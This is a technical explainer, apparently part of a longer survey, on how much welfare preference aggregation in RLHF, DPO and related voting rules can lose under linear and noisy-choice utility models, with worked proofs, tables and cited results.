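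*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* introduced linear social choice, in which a response is a list of d numbers, its embedding, and a user has a weight for each of them. The user's utility is the inner product of the two lists: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. If the features are detail and brevity, a response at (0.8, 0.2) is worth 0.8 to a user who cares only about detail and 0.5 to one who weights both equally. Ge and colleagues were the first to study distortion in this setting. They impose three conditions:

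- **Non-negativity.** No feature or weight is below 0.
- **Normalisation.** Each response's features sum to 1, and so do each user's weights.
- **Expressiveness.** Each user's list of weights is a weighted average of the available responses' embeddings, so the responses are varied enough to reflect what users want.

Unit-sum utilities are the special case where each response consists entirely of one feature and no two responses share a feature. The lower bounds for that model therefore apply here with d in place of m, so distortion is at least of order d² for a deterministic rule and √d for a lottery.

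Plurality by itself doesn't remove the dependence on m, since its winner may still have only 1/m of the votes. Maximum coordinate plurality fixes this with a shortlist. For each feature, it selects the response with the highest value, and then it holds a plurality vote among the selected responses, of which there are at most d. The proof of its guarantee is short:

1. A user's d weights sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/d or more. Call that feature i.
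2. The user's weights are an average of embeddings, so some response has at least 1/d of feature i. The shortlisted response for feature i has at least as much.
3. That response is worth at least 1/d · 1/d = 1/d² to the user, and the user's favourite on the shortlist is worth no less.
4. The plurality winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the users, so its welfare is at least 1/d³. No response has a welfare above 1.

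The distortion is therefore at most d³, which is 1,000 for ten features. The best deterministic rule may do better, but the earlier example with ten alternatives shows that it cannot guarantee a distortion below 21.

A lottery can beat the d³ bound without using any votes. If a lottery over responses has an average embedding of (1/d, …, 1/d), every user gets an expected utility of 1/d from it, because the weights sum to 1. Such a lottery may not exist, but Ge and colleagues prove that the lottery whose average embedding is closest to this point in KL divergence still gives every user at least 1/d, so its distortion is at most d.

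They then adapt the stable lottery rule by replacing its uniform draw from all m alternatives with this lottery and setting the committee size to √d. The earlier proof still works with d in place of m, so the distortion is at most 2√d. With 100 features, that bound is 20, however many responses there are. No rule can achieve a slower growth rate than √d.

All three methods need the embeddings. A rule given only rankings can still draw a committee of 2d responses from a stable lottery and pick a member at random. The best response has welfare w of at least 1/d, because the lottery described above exists even if nobody can compute it. On average, at most 1/(2d) of users prefer the best response to every committee member, which is at most w/2. The members' combined welfare is therefore at least w/2 on average, so a random member's expected welfare is at least w/(4d). This makes the distortion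 at most 4d, although the optimum without embeddings could be as low as order √d. Nobody has yet found a deterministic rule whose distortion is bounded in terms of d alone without the embeddings, or shown that none exists.

The exponents depend on the normalisation. If the squares of the entries, rather than the entries themselves, sum to 1, the bound for maximum coordinate plurality improves to order d², and the lower bound for deterministic rules falls to order d^(3/2).

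### Why duplicates do no harm

Under the unit-sum scale, adding a paraphrase of a response halved the response's value to a user who liked nothing else. With linear utilities, the paraphrase has the same embedding as the response, so it has the same utility. Adding it changes neither the other utilities nor d, so bounds in d stay the same. A near-duplicate has almost the same utility as the original. Since a user's weights sum to 1, changing each feature of a response's embedding by at most 0.01 changes the response's utility by at most 0.01.

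This protects the guarantee, but copies can still change which response a rule elects. Suppose each of ten features has one pure response, except the first, which has 100 identical copies. A hundred users care only about the first feature, and each votes for a different copy. Two other users weight all features equally, so every response is worth 0.1 to them, and both happen to vote for the second feature's response. Plurality elects that response with two votes, since each copy has only one. Its total utility is 0.2, whereas any copy would have given 100.2. Maximum coordinate plurality shortlists only one copy, which then wins with 100 votes.

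The harmonic rule, one of the best under unit-sum utilities, also has no bound on its distortion in terms of d. If everyone values one response at 1 and there are 999 copies of a worthless one, the rule picks the good response only about 7% of the time, and less often as more copies are added.

### The best choice for a given set of rankings

Ge and colleagues show how to compute the choice with the lowest distortion for the particular set of rankings a developer has, whereas worst-case bounds cover every possible set. Each ranking narrows down a user's weights, because a user who ranks x above y must have weights that make x worth at least as much as y. Welfare depends only on the average of all users' weights, so the developer only needs to know which averages are possible.

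Suppose there are two features and three responses, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.5, 0.5). Two users rank A first, then C, then B, and a third user has the reverse ranking. The first two users must put at least half their weight on the first feature, and the third user must put at most half on it. The average weight on that feature, p, can therefore be anything from 1/3 to 5/6. The welfare of A is p, that of B is 1 − p, and that of C is always 0.5.

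| Choice | Worst p | Distortion on these rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2 |
| B | 5/6 | 5 |
| C | 5/6 | 1.67 |
| A with probability 8/13, B with 5/13 | either end | 1.44 |

The best single option is C, which no user ranks first. Under unit-sum utilities, choosing such an option could have unbounded distortion, but here the embedding shows that C is worth 0.5 to every user, so the rule can choose it as a compromise.

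With more features and responses, a linear program finds the lottery that guarantees the largest possible fraction of the best achievable welfare for every possible average user. There are infinitely many such users, so the practical version starts with a few, solves the problem, searches for an average user for whom the solution falls short, adds that user and repeats. The method needs only pairwise comparisons, so it also accepts partial rankings. But it assumes every comparison is correct, so one mistaken answer can exclude a user's true weights or leave no weights that fit all the answers.

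Ge and colleagues tested these rules on two data sets. The first was MovieLens, with 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films by 1,000 people. They fitted non-negative, normalised vectors to the ratings and, for each number of features, sampled 20 sets of votes with 100 voters and 25 films. The second was a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. They embedded the statements with a language model, then reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions.

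The optimised rules had the lowest distortion on both data sets, as expected, since they are designed to minimise it. Their advantage over the other rules appeared to grow with the number of features. Distortion also fell as features were added, although the theoretical lower bounds rise, possibly because embeddings spread over more features look more alike to every user, which would bring the utilities closer together. When Ge and colleagues measured welfare with the fitted utilities instead of the worst case, even plurality did surprisingly well. The MovieLens utilities come from a model that already has the assumed structure, so these results can't show whether people's real utilities have it.

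### Do real reward models fit?

Linearity is the easiest of the assumptions to defend. A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's last hidden layer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls linear utility standard in theoretical analyses of RLHF, and notes that richer features can capture preferences that are not linear in simpler ones. But richer features raise d, which weakens the bounds. With 4,096 features, a common hidden-layer size, 2√d is 128, and the rule could still lose more than 99% of the achievable welfare.

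Non-negativity fits less well, because Wojtowicz and colleagues let features and weights take any real value, as in actual networks, and users can dislike a feature. Replacing each signed feature with a non-negative pair, such as length and brevity, would remove the negative values but break expressiveness. The two values in a pair always add up to the same total, so every average of responses also gives each pair that total. The weights of a user who cares more about length than about tone therefore cannot be such an average.

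A less obvious drawback of normalising the responses is that, if every response's features sum to 1, no response can be better than another on one feature without being worse on some other. A correct, clear answer could score higher than a garbled one on both correctness and clarity only if the garbled one scored higher on something else. Adding a feature that nobody values would remove this restriction, but expressiveness would then require each user's weights to be an average of responses with none of that feature, meaning responses with no such flaws. Normalising the weights also gives every user equal influence, as the unit-sum scale does.

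The linear model also has some of the metric model's difficulty representing easygoing users, who would be happy with either of two very different responses. A user who weights detail and brevity equally values a purely detailed response and a purely brief one at 0.5 each, and no choice of weights can raise both values above 0.5. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem because they assume no such structure in utilities and rely instead on the noise in people's choices.

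## How much loss is unavoidable when people's choices are noisy?

In an exact ranking, a preference of 0.01 looks the same as a preference of 1. In noisy choices it doesn't, because people often go against a weak preference and rarely against a strong one. Alipour and Goyal describe the noise as a series of random shocks. Each time a user considers an alternative, a shock raises or lowers how good it seems, and the user picks whichever alternative seems better at that moment. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/β, the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 4.6 the shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so they often overturn a preference of 0.1 but hardly ever a preference of 1:

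| Utility gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better alternative | 50% | 61% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

If one user compared x and y many times, with fresh shocks each time, and chose x with frequency p, developers could estimate the user's utility gap as ln(p/(1 − p))/β. A user who picks x 91% of the time therefore prefers it by about 0.5. The choices don't reveal absolute utilities, since adding a constant to all of a user's utilities would not change any choice, but the gaps are enough to find the alternative with the highest average utility. With that much data from every user, distortion would be 1, as Gölz and colleagues point out.

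### One answer from each user

Suppose that each user compares x and y only once, and x wins 61% of the comparisons. Every user might prefer x by 0.1, or 23% of users might prefer x by a full point while the rest are indifferent, since 0.23 · 99% + 0.77 · 50% is also about 61%. The average gap is 0.1 in the first population and 0.23 in the second, but the data look the same however many users answer.

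Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that single answers reveal the average of σ(β · gap) across users, whereas welfare depends on the average utility gap itself. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method can learn average utility from anonymous comparisons.

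The loss comes from the curvature of σ, not from the randomness of choices. Gölz and colleagues contrast their setting with a simpler one studied by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each voter's utilities sum to 1 and the voter votes for an alternative with probability equal to its utility. Someone with utilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 votes for the first alternative 70% of the time. An alternative's expected share of the vote then equals its welfare, so one vote per person is enough to find the best alternative in a large electorate. Comparisons would work similarly if choice probabilities were linear in utility. If users preferred x to y with probability 1/2 + (u(x) − u(y))/2, the welfare gap could be read directly from the win rate.

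### The noisy-choice model

To find out how much welfare can be lost because of the curvature, Gölz and colleagues use their model of individual Bradley–Terry choices with unlimited data. All users share the same β, but their utilities can take any values between 0 and 1, so they need not sum to 1 and users can disagree in any way. The comparison distribution gives every alternative some probability. If each comparison comes from a new user, the data reveal the exact win rate of every pair and nothing else. The rule may also use the value of β.

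The common β serves the same purpose as normalisation in the classical theory. A group whose utilities were all a thousand times smaller than everyone else's would choose almost at random and hardly affect the win rates. A common β is a strong assumption, however, because a user who chooses carelessly is indistinguishable from one who has little at stake.

Gölz and colleagues suggest ln 99, or about 4.6, as a plausible value of β, which corresponds to a 1% error rate at the largest possible utility gap.

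### From win rates to welfare

Since σ is curved, a win rate does not determine a welfare gap, but it does limit it. Gölz and colleagues derive the limits by comparing the curve with two straight lines. The tangent to σ at 0 has slope L = 1/4. The chord from the curve's midpoint to its value at β has slope

ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

At β = ln 99, ℓ is 0.49/4.6, or about 0.107. To the right of 0, the curve flattens, so it lies below the tangent and above the chord. To the left of 0, it is the other way round.

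1. If a user likes x at least as much as y, the tangent shows that the user's chance of picking x exceeds 1/2 by at most βL(u(x) − u(y)). Because ℓ is smaller than L and utilities are never negative, this is at most β(L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)).
2. If the user likes y more, the chance of picking x is below 1/2, and the chord shows that it falls short by at least βℓ(u(y) − u(x)). The same expression, β(L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)), is therefore again an upper limit on the chance minus 1/2.
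3. The expression contains only multiples of u(x) and u(y), so averaging it over all users replaces the utilities with welfare.

The result is the linearisation lemma:

win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ β(L · W(x) − ℓ · W(y))

Suppose x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. The left side is then at least 0, so W(y) is at most L/ℓ times W(x). In other words, whatever the population, the winner of a two-way contest can be worse than the loser by a factor of at most L/ℓ. Substituting the formula for σ gives

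L/ℓ = (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) = D*(β)

which is the optimal factor.

Without noise, majority voting between two alternatives has no such limit. In the three-user example where A won although B was 17 times as good, noise at β = 4.6 would reverse the result. The two users who slightly preferred A would pick it 51% of the time and the third 1% of the time, so A would win 34% of comparisons.

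The optimal factor also measures how much the win rate over-represents weak preferences. A hundred users who each prefer x by 0.01 gain as much from x in total as one user who prefers it by 1. But if each user answers once, the hundred users give x 1.15 more expected wins than an even split would, while the one user gives it only 0.49 more. Per unit of utility, the weak preferences therefore count 2.34 times as much, which is the value of D*(ln 99).

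| β | Chance of picking an alternative worth 0 over one worth 1 | D*(β) | Share of the best welfare this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 76% |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

When β is near 0, the factor is close to 1, because utility gaps then span only the nearly straight middle of the curve. When β is large, the factor is close to β/2. More reliable choices therefore make the worst case worse, because people make fewer of the mistakes that help distinguish strong preferences from moderate ones.

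That does not make careless annotators desirable, because the model assumes unlimited data. Suppose every user prefers x by 0.1. At β = 4.6, x wins 61% of comparisons, and it takes about 20 comparisons to bring the standard error down to x's 11-point lead over an even split. At β = 0.1, x wins 50.25%, and it takes about 40,000 comparisons to bring the standard error down to x's 0.25-point lead.

### A population where every comparison is a coin toss

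With more than two alternatives, maximal lotteries still guarantee a distortion of at most D*(β). Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion when each user answers once and there are many alternatives. They prove this by constructing a population whose comparisons contain no information.

A minority of users value one alternative, a, at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value a at 0 and everything else at a small amount ε. The proof sets the minority's share at

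(σ(βε) − 1/2)/(σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1)

so that the two groups' influences cancel. With β = ln 99 and ε = 0.1, the minority is 18.7% of users. They pick a over any other alternative 99% of the time, and the majority pick it 38.7% of the time. The win rate of a is therefore 0.187 · 0.99 + 0.813 · 0.387 = 0.5. Every user is indifferent among the other alternatives, so those comparisons are also even.

The welfare of a is 0.187, while that of each other alternative is 0.813 · 0.1 = 0.081, so a is 2.30 times as good. A smaller ε makes the majority's preferences weaker and so gives them more influence per unit of utility, which raises the ratio towards D*(β):

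| ε | Minority's share | Welfare of a | Welfare of each other alternative | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.455 | 0.273 | 1.67 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.30 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |

The last column is a reason not to overinterpret the exact worst-case ratio. The ratio is highest when even the best alternative is worth little on average, so the absolute loss is small. But at ε = 0.1, the loss is substantial both as a ratio and in absolute terms.

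To see why no rule can find a, consider m such populations that differ only in which of the m alternatives is best. Every comparison is a fair coin toss in all of them, so the data have the same distribution, and a rule must choose any given alternative with the same probability in every population. These probabilities add up to 1 across the alternatives, so the rule chooses at least one alternative with probability 1/m or less, and that alternative is the best in one of the populations. With 100 alternatives and ε = 0.1, the rule's expected welfare in that population is at most 0.01 · 0.187 + 0.99 · 0.081 = 0.082, so the best alternative's welfare is at least 2.27 times as high.

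The argument applies however the rule works. Even a rule given β, the sizes of the two groups and all their utilities will fail without information about which alternative is special. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* shows that the bound holds at every sample size, even if the learner chooses each pair based on earlier answers. The bound also applies to RLHF and DPO, since a KL limit can be too loose to have any effect. On these data, RLHF would fit the same reward to every response, and with any KL penalty it would return the reference policy unchanged.

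The number of alternatives, m, matters much less here than in the classical theory. As ε shrinks, the construction gives a lower bound of 1.40 for two alternatives, 2.07 for ten and 2.31 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 2.34. If β grows while m stays fixed, the bound instead approaches m, which is the best possible guarantee from exact rankings when utilities have no common scale. The two theories therefore agree as the noise vanishes.

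All these figures apply to rules that may use lotteries. Alipour and Goyal prove a higher bound for deterministic rules that see only win rates rounded to some fixed precision, such as whole percentages, or only the majority winner of each pair. For large β, these rules have distortion of at least about 0.625β, compared with 0.5β for the best lottery.

### Several answers from each user

The coin-toss argument fails if users answer more than once, because each user's answers are correlated. Someone who picks *a* the first time probably belongs to the minority and will probably pick it again. For two or more comparisons per user, Gölz and colleagues therefore prove the bound only for rules that choose a Condorcet loser (an alternative that loses to every other by majority) with probability at most 1/m.

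The proof changes the population slightly. If the majority value the other alternatives at 0.101 instead of 0.1, the win rate of a drops to 49.9%, so a narrowly loses to every other alternative even though its welfare is still 2.28 times as high. A rule that meets the condition can then choose a with probability at most 1/m, however many answers each user provides, so it loses about as much welfare as before. The condition seems reasonable, and both Borda and maximal lotteries satisfy it, so the bound covers RLHF and NLHF. A similar argument covers rules that choose a Condorcet winner (an alternative that beats every other by majority) with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

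A rule that ignores such conditions could use the relations between a user's answers to do better, but two answers per user help only to a limited extent. Suppose that, in the population with ε = 0.1, a user's choices are independent once we know the user's utilities. A user who compares alternative a with others twice chooses it both times or rejects it both times in 61% of cases, while two comparisons among the other alternatives have matching results only half the time. A rule could therefore identify a as unusual, but not whether it is unusually good or bad.

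Suppose we reverse everyone's preferences, so that the minority value everything except a at 1, and the majority value only a, at 0.1. Now a is the worst alternative. But in both populations 30.5% of users pick a twice, 30.5% reject it twice and the rest split their answers, so a rule must choose a with the same probability in both. The best it can do is choose a with probability 1/2, and it still loses a factor of 1.40 in each population as ε shrinks. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same user to correct DPO's objective approximately, and this example shows why no use of such pairs can recover average utility in every population.

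A third independent answer from each user separates these two populations. In the original population, 23% of users pick a all three times and 19% reject it all three times. In the reversed population, these figures are swapped. A rule that checked for this pattern could pick a and beat the bound, even if a narrowly lost every majority vote. Gölz and colleagues call such a rule "arguably unnatural", but the pattern is real evidence that the users who favour a care more than those who don't.

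Three answers per user are not always enough, however. Let p be the probability that a given user picks x over y. With d independent answers to the same question, the probability of any pattern of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the data depend only on the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The user's utility gap between x and y, ln(p/(1 − p))/β, is not a polynomial in p. Aiyer and Shao use this to construct, for every d, two populations that produce identical data but have opposite average gaps. The average gaps in these constructions shrink exponentially as d grows. Ranking alternatives whose average utilities differ by at least Δ therefore requires on the order of log(1/Δ) answers from each user, and they prove that this many is also enough.

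This result depends on the noise being independent across answers. A person who sees the same two responses again may remember their first choice, so Gölz and colleagues allow repeated answers to be perfectly correlated, in which case the repeats add no information. Comparing a with three different alternatives avoids repeating a question, and in the example it works equally well because each user values those alternatives equally. But if the user forms one impression of a and keeps it, all three answers share the noise in that impression. The same happens when a user submits a ranking in Alipour and Goyal's model.

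Existing data sets are not well suited to the task either. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 data set from the public comparison site LM Arena, in which about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. InstructGPT's contractors each gave far more answers, but across thousands of prompts, and a user's preferences on one prompt may not carry over to another.

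## How much welfare can RLHF lose when it may move freely from its starting model?

When each user answers once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below the optimal factor D*(β), which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. RLHF is easiest to compare with this bound when there is no KL limit, because the last step of training then moves all probability to the response with the highest fitted reward. The loss therefore depends only on which response that is.

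### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

In RLHF, the Borda score of a response is its average win rate against a response drawn from the comparison distribution μ, where a comparison with itself counts as 1/2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by Borda score when every pair is compared equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for any μ, assuming unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response.

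1. At the best fit, no small change to r(x) improves the likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average win rate the model predicts for x must equal the actual one: the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over y drawn from μ is the Borda score of x.
2. That average rises with r(x), and it is the same function of the reward for every response. A higher reward therefore always goes with a higher Borda score.

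The proof assumes nothing about how users choose. Its first step uses an identity that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 in work on scoring tournaments, though he assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model generated the results.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which the Borda winner does not have the highest welfare. Rescaled to utilities between 0 and 1, it looks like this:

| | Share of users | a | b | c |
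|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group 3 | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Welfare | | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Suppose users choose without error and every pair is equally common. Response a beats both others by majority and has more than twice the welfare of b. But the best-fitting rewards are 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c, so RLHF chooses b. These rewards imply the following win rates:

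| | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

All three fitted win rates are wrong, but they give each response the correct average win rate, which is 60% for a, 65% for b and 25% for c. Response b ranks first because it beats c so often, even though nobody gains more than 0.1 from having b instead of c.

The outcome also depends on how often annotators see c, the worst response. If c makes up less than a quarter of the draws from μ, a has the highest Borda score, even though users' preferences have not changed.

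Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when users choose without error, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile within each user's utilities. A step from third place to second therefore counts as much as a step from second to first, whatever the gaps in utility. Noise in users' choices partly corrects this. At β = 4.6, most users would barely notice the difference between b and c, so b would beat c only 59% of the time, and a would have the highest score.

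The bias remains even when choices are noisy. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyzes the case where users' utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between compared responses are Gaussian. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the users' utilities, where each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) and p is the user's probability of picking the first response of a pair. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a choice the user makes 99% of the time, hesitant users count more than decided ones.

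Mixed preferences do not always cause a loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the welfare order if users' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, under a mild condition on that distribution. In the example, the distributions differ because users disagree far more about a than about b or c.

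### DPO reaches the same policy

Gölz and colleagues show that in their model, DPO, which fits the policy directly, produces the same policy as RLHF with the same λ. DPO substitutes its expression for the reward into the likelihood that RLHF maximises, so both methods find the same rewards, up to a constant. The substitution is algebraic, so it holds even when no single Bradley–Terry model describes the users.

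As λ approaches 0, this policy puts all its probability on the Borda winner, even if that option's reward is only slightly higher than the others'. DPO therefore has the same distortion as RLHF. Gölz and colleagues add that IPO, a related method that optimises average win rates directly, also matches both when the policy is unconstrained.

The equivalence with Borda is less exact for real reward models, which compute features of a response and then a reward from those features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies the effect of these features. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. If two of them have identical features, they must get the same reward, which contradicts the two-thirds win rate between them. If all three have different features, the model can give them different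 rewards, but no set of rewards reproduces a cycle.

Dong and colleagues split the excess prediction loss into a part due to merged responses and a part due to preferences that no single score can fit. Under a mild assumption, richer features lower their bound on the first part and raise their bound on the second. Similar results hold for DPO. In their experiments, which included three real preference data sets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This loss measures how well a model predicts choices, so it does not translate directly into welfare.

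Shared features can also break Borda's guarantee that x scores higher than y if every user ranks x above y. Halpern and colleagues report that when the reward must be linear in fixed features, the fitted reward can be higher for y even when everyone prefers x. The bounds below therefore apply to RLHF with a freely fitted reward, and real reward models could do worse.

### The first upper bound: D*(β)²

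Borda has unbounded distortion when people rank responses exactly by utility, but Gölz and colleagues prove that under noisy choice its distortion is at most D*(β)², regardless of the number of responses.

The proof applies the linearisation lemma to two Borda scores. The lemma limits how far a win rate can depart from the welfare of the two responses. Let w be the Borda winner, v the response with the highest welfare, and W(μ) the expected welfare of a response drawn from μ. As before, L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at 0, ℓ is the slope of the chord, and L/ℓ = D*.

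1. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so Borda scores average 1/2 over μ, and the score of w is at least 1/2. By the lemma, it is also at most 1/2 + β(L · W(w) − ℓ · W(μ)). Hence W(μ) is at most D* · W(w).
2. The score of v is no higher than that of w. Swapping the two responses in the lemma turns its upper limit into a lower one, so the score of v is at least 1/2 + β(ℓ · W(v) − L · W(μ)). Combining this with the upper limit for w gives W(v) ≤ D* · W(w) + (D* − 1) · W(μ).
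3. Replacing W(μ) by its limit from the first step gives W(v) ≤ D* · W(w) + (D* − 1) · D* · W(w), which is D*² · W(w).

At β = 4.6 the bound is 5.50, so RLHF would keep at least 18% of the best achievable welfare. For large β, the bound grows like β²/4.

### The improved upper bound: 2D*(β)

Alipour and Goyal reduce the bound to 2D*(β), or 4.69 at β = 4.6, by improving the second step of the proof. The older proof bounds the scores of w and v separately and assumes the worst-case opponents each time, although w and v face the same opponents. Alipour and Goyal compare both scores with a common baseline, the chance that a user would pick a response worth 0 over the opponent y.

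- The winner w beats y more often than the worthless response would, but by at most βL · u(w), because the slope of σ never exceeds L.
- The best response v beats y more often than the worthless response would by at least βℓ · (u(v) − u(y)). If the user prefers v to y, this follows from the chord. If not, the expression is zero or negative, and v still does at least as well as a worthless response.

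Averaged over users and opponents, the baseline is the same for w and v, so it cancels when we compare their scores. What remains is

W(v) ≤ D* · W(w) + W(μ)

The first step still limits W(μ) to D* · W(w), which makes the total at most 2D* · W(w).

The two proofs differ only in the multiplier of W(μ), which is D* − 1 in the older one and 1 in the newer one, so the older bound is smaller whenever D* is below 2. This happens for β below about 3.8, where users pick a worthless response over a perfect one more than about 2% of the time. For any given β, the smaller bound is the better one to use.

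Alipour and Goyal state their theorem for voters who submit full rankings, which makes every pair equally common, but developers show some responses far more often than others. The newer bound also covers this case, because the inequalities above hold for each opponent separately and so still hold when averaged with any weights. Alipour and Goyal make the same point about their own proof. The argument does require the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from μ.

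### A population where RLHF loses more than the optimal factor

Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda cannot match the optimal factor. Their construction has three responses and three groups of users. With β = 4.6, one version is:

| | Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18.7% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 14.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Group 3 | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Welfare | | 0.252 | 0.187 | 0.088 |

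Suppose b makes up 95% of the draws from μ, and a and c make up 2.5% each. Borda scores then depend almost entirely on how often each response beats b, which is 50% of the time for a and 50.7% for c. The Borda scores are 50.5% for c, 50.2% for a and 50.0% for b, so RLHF chooses c, although a gives 2.86 times as much welfare. Response a beats c 57% of the time, but annotators rarely see that pair.

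Two distortions multiply here. The first is between b and c. As in the coin-toss population, a large group with a weak preference for c offsets a small group with a strong preference for b, even though b is 2.1 times as good as c. The second is between a and b. Group 1 prefers b to a by only 0.43 but picks b 88% of the time, which offsets group 2's full-point preference for a. The two responses are therefore tied, although a is 1.35 times as good as b.

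Let γ be group 1's preference for b over a, 0.43 in the table. As the value of c shrinks towards 0, the loss approaches

D*(β) · [1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2)]

The factor in brackets is the welfare of a divided by that of b. It is above 1 for every γ between 0 and 1, so RLHF's guarantee is worse than the optimal factor at every noise level. When β is large, even a small γ makes group 1 pick b almost every time. Groups 1 and 2 must then be about the same size for a and b to tie, and a is worth nearly 1 to both groups while b is worth 1 to only one of them. The factor in brackets approaches 2 and D* approaches β/2, so the loss approaches β. This is the lower bound (1 − o(1))β, where o(1) vanishes as β grows.

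A comparison distribution dominated by one response is quite plausible, because annotators mostly see responses from the reference policy, which may answer a prompt in much the same way nearly every time. The lower bound also doesn't require unequal weights, because 38 copies of b alongside one a and one c, all equally common, have the same effect as giving b a weight of 95%.

Choosing the worst γ for each β gives these bounds:

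| β | Optimal factor D* | RLHF: lower bound | RLHF: D*² | RLHF: 2D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 17.7 | 100 | 20.0 |

For large β, the lower bound and the newer upper bound both approach β, so RLHF's distortion is about twice the optimal factor. It does not grow with the number of responses. When choices are very noisy, RLHF is close to optimal. At β = 4.6, the exact distortion is unknown but lies between 3.15 and 4.69.

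Gölz and colleagues point out that the same analysis applies to LM Arena's leaderboard, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people who compare the answers of two chatbots. Here the alternatives are the chatbots, and welfare is a chatbot's average usefulness over users and prompts. At β = 4.6, the top-ranked chatbot could be only about a third as useful as another one. The upper bounds may not cover this case because the site shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so the two chatbots in a comparison are not drawn independently.

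### How much data the guarantee needs

All these figures assume unlimited comparisons. For n users, Gölz and colleagues guarantee the same share of the best welfare as in their D*² bound, minus two error terms that shrink as 1/√n and 1/n.

Both terms are large when some response rarely appears in comparisons, because its Borda score then rests on few answers and it could win by chance. They also grow as β falls, because choices become noisier and carry less information about welfare. Collecting more comparisons from each user reduces the first term only up to a point, after which only new users help, because a user's repeated answers may add no information.

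The number of responses therefore affects how much data RLHF needs. With m responses, the rarest has a probability of at most 1/m, and the number of users needed grows at least as fast as m² if each user answers once. For 100 equally common responses at β = 4.6, the first error term falls to 0.01 at about 5 million users, ignoring constant factors. This is a worst-case limit, and typical errors may be much smaller. But a language model can produce far more than 100 responses to a prompt, and most of them never appear in any comparison. For those responses, RLHF relies on the reward model to generalise from others, and the distortion bounds do not account for this generalisation.

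## How much more can RLHF lose when it must stay close to its starting model?

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score, so the rewards of the other responses don't matter. A limit can rule out that response, and RLHF must then choose among lower-ranked ones. How much welfare is lost then depends on whether the rewards of those responses reflect their welfare.

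### What a KL limit allows

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with probability p. A policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference policy, which is 0.69 for p = 1/2, 4.6 for p = 1% and 13.8 for p = one in a million. If the KL divergence can be at most τ = 1, a policy can therefore always give the response with p = 1/2, but it can give the one-in-a-million response only about 9.5% of the time.

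As before, the benchmark for distortion is the best policy within the same fixed limit. Suppose the reference policy picks each of two responses half the time, their welfare is 0.1 and 0, and τ = 1. A method that returns the reference policy unchanged then has a distortion of 2. If the benchmark included only policies no further from the reference than the method's own output, its distortion would be 1, the lowest possible value.

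This weaker benchmark applies to developers who use a KL penalty instead of a limit. If the penalty is so strong that the model barely changes, a distortion bound is easy to meet and has little value.

### A response that annotators see but the model almost never gives

Gölz and colleagues prove that, under a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three kinds of response. We can think of c as a thorough answer from a much stronger model, and of a and b as two brief answers that the model in training actually produces. At β = 10, one version is:

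| | Share of users | a | b | c | Picks a over c | Picks b over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.982% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0123% | 0.0045% |
| Minority | 0.018% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 99.995% |
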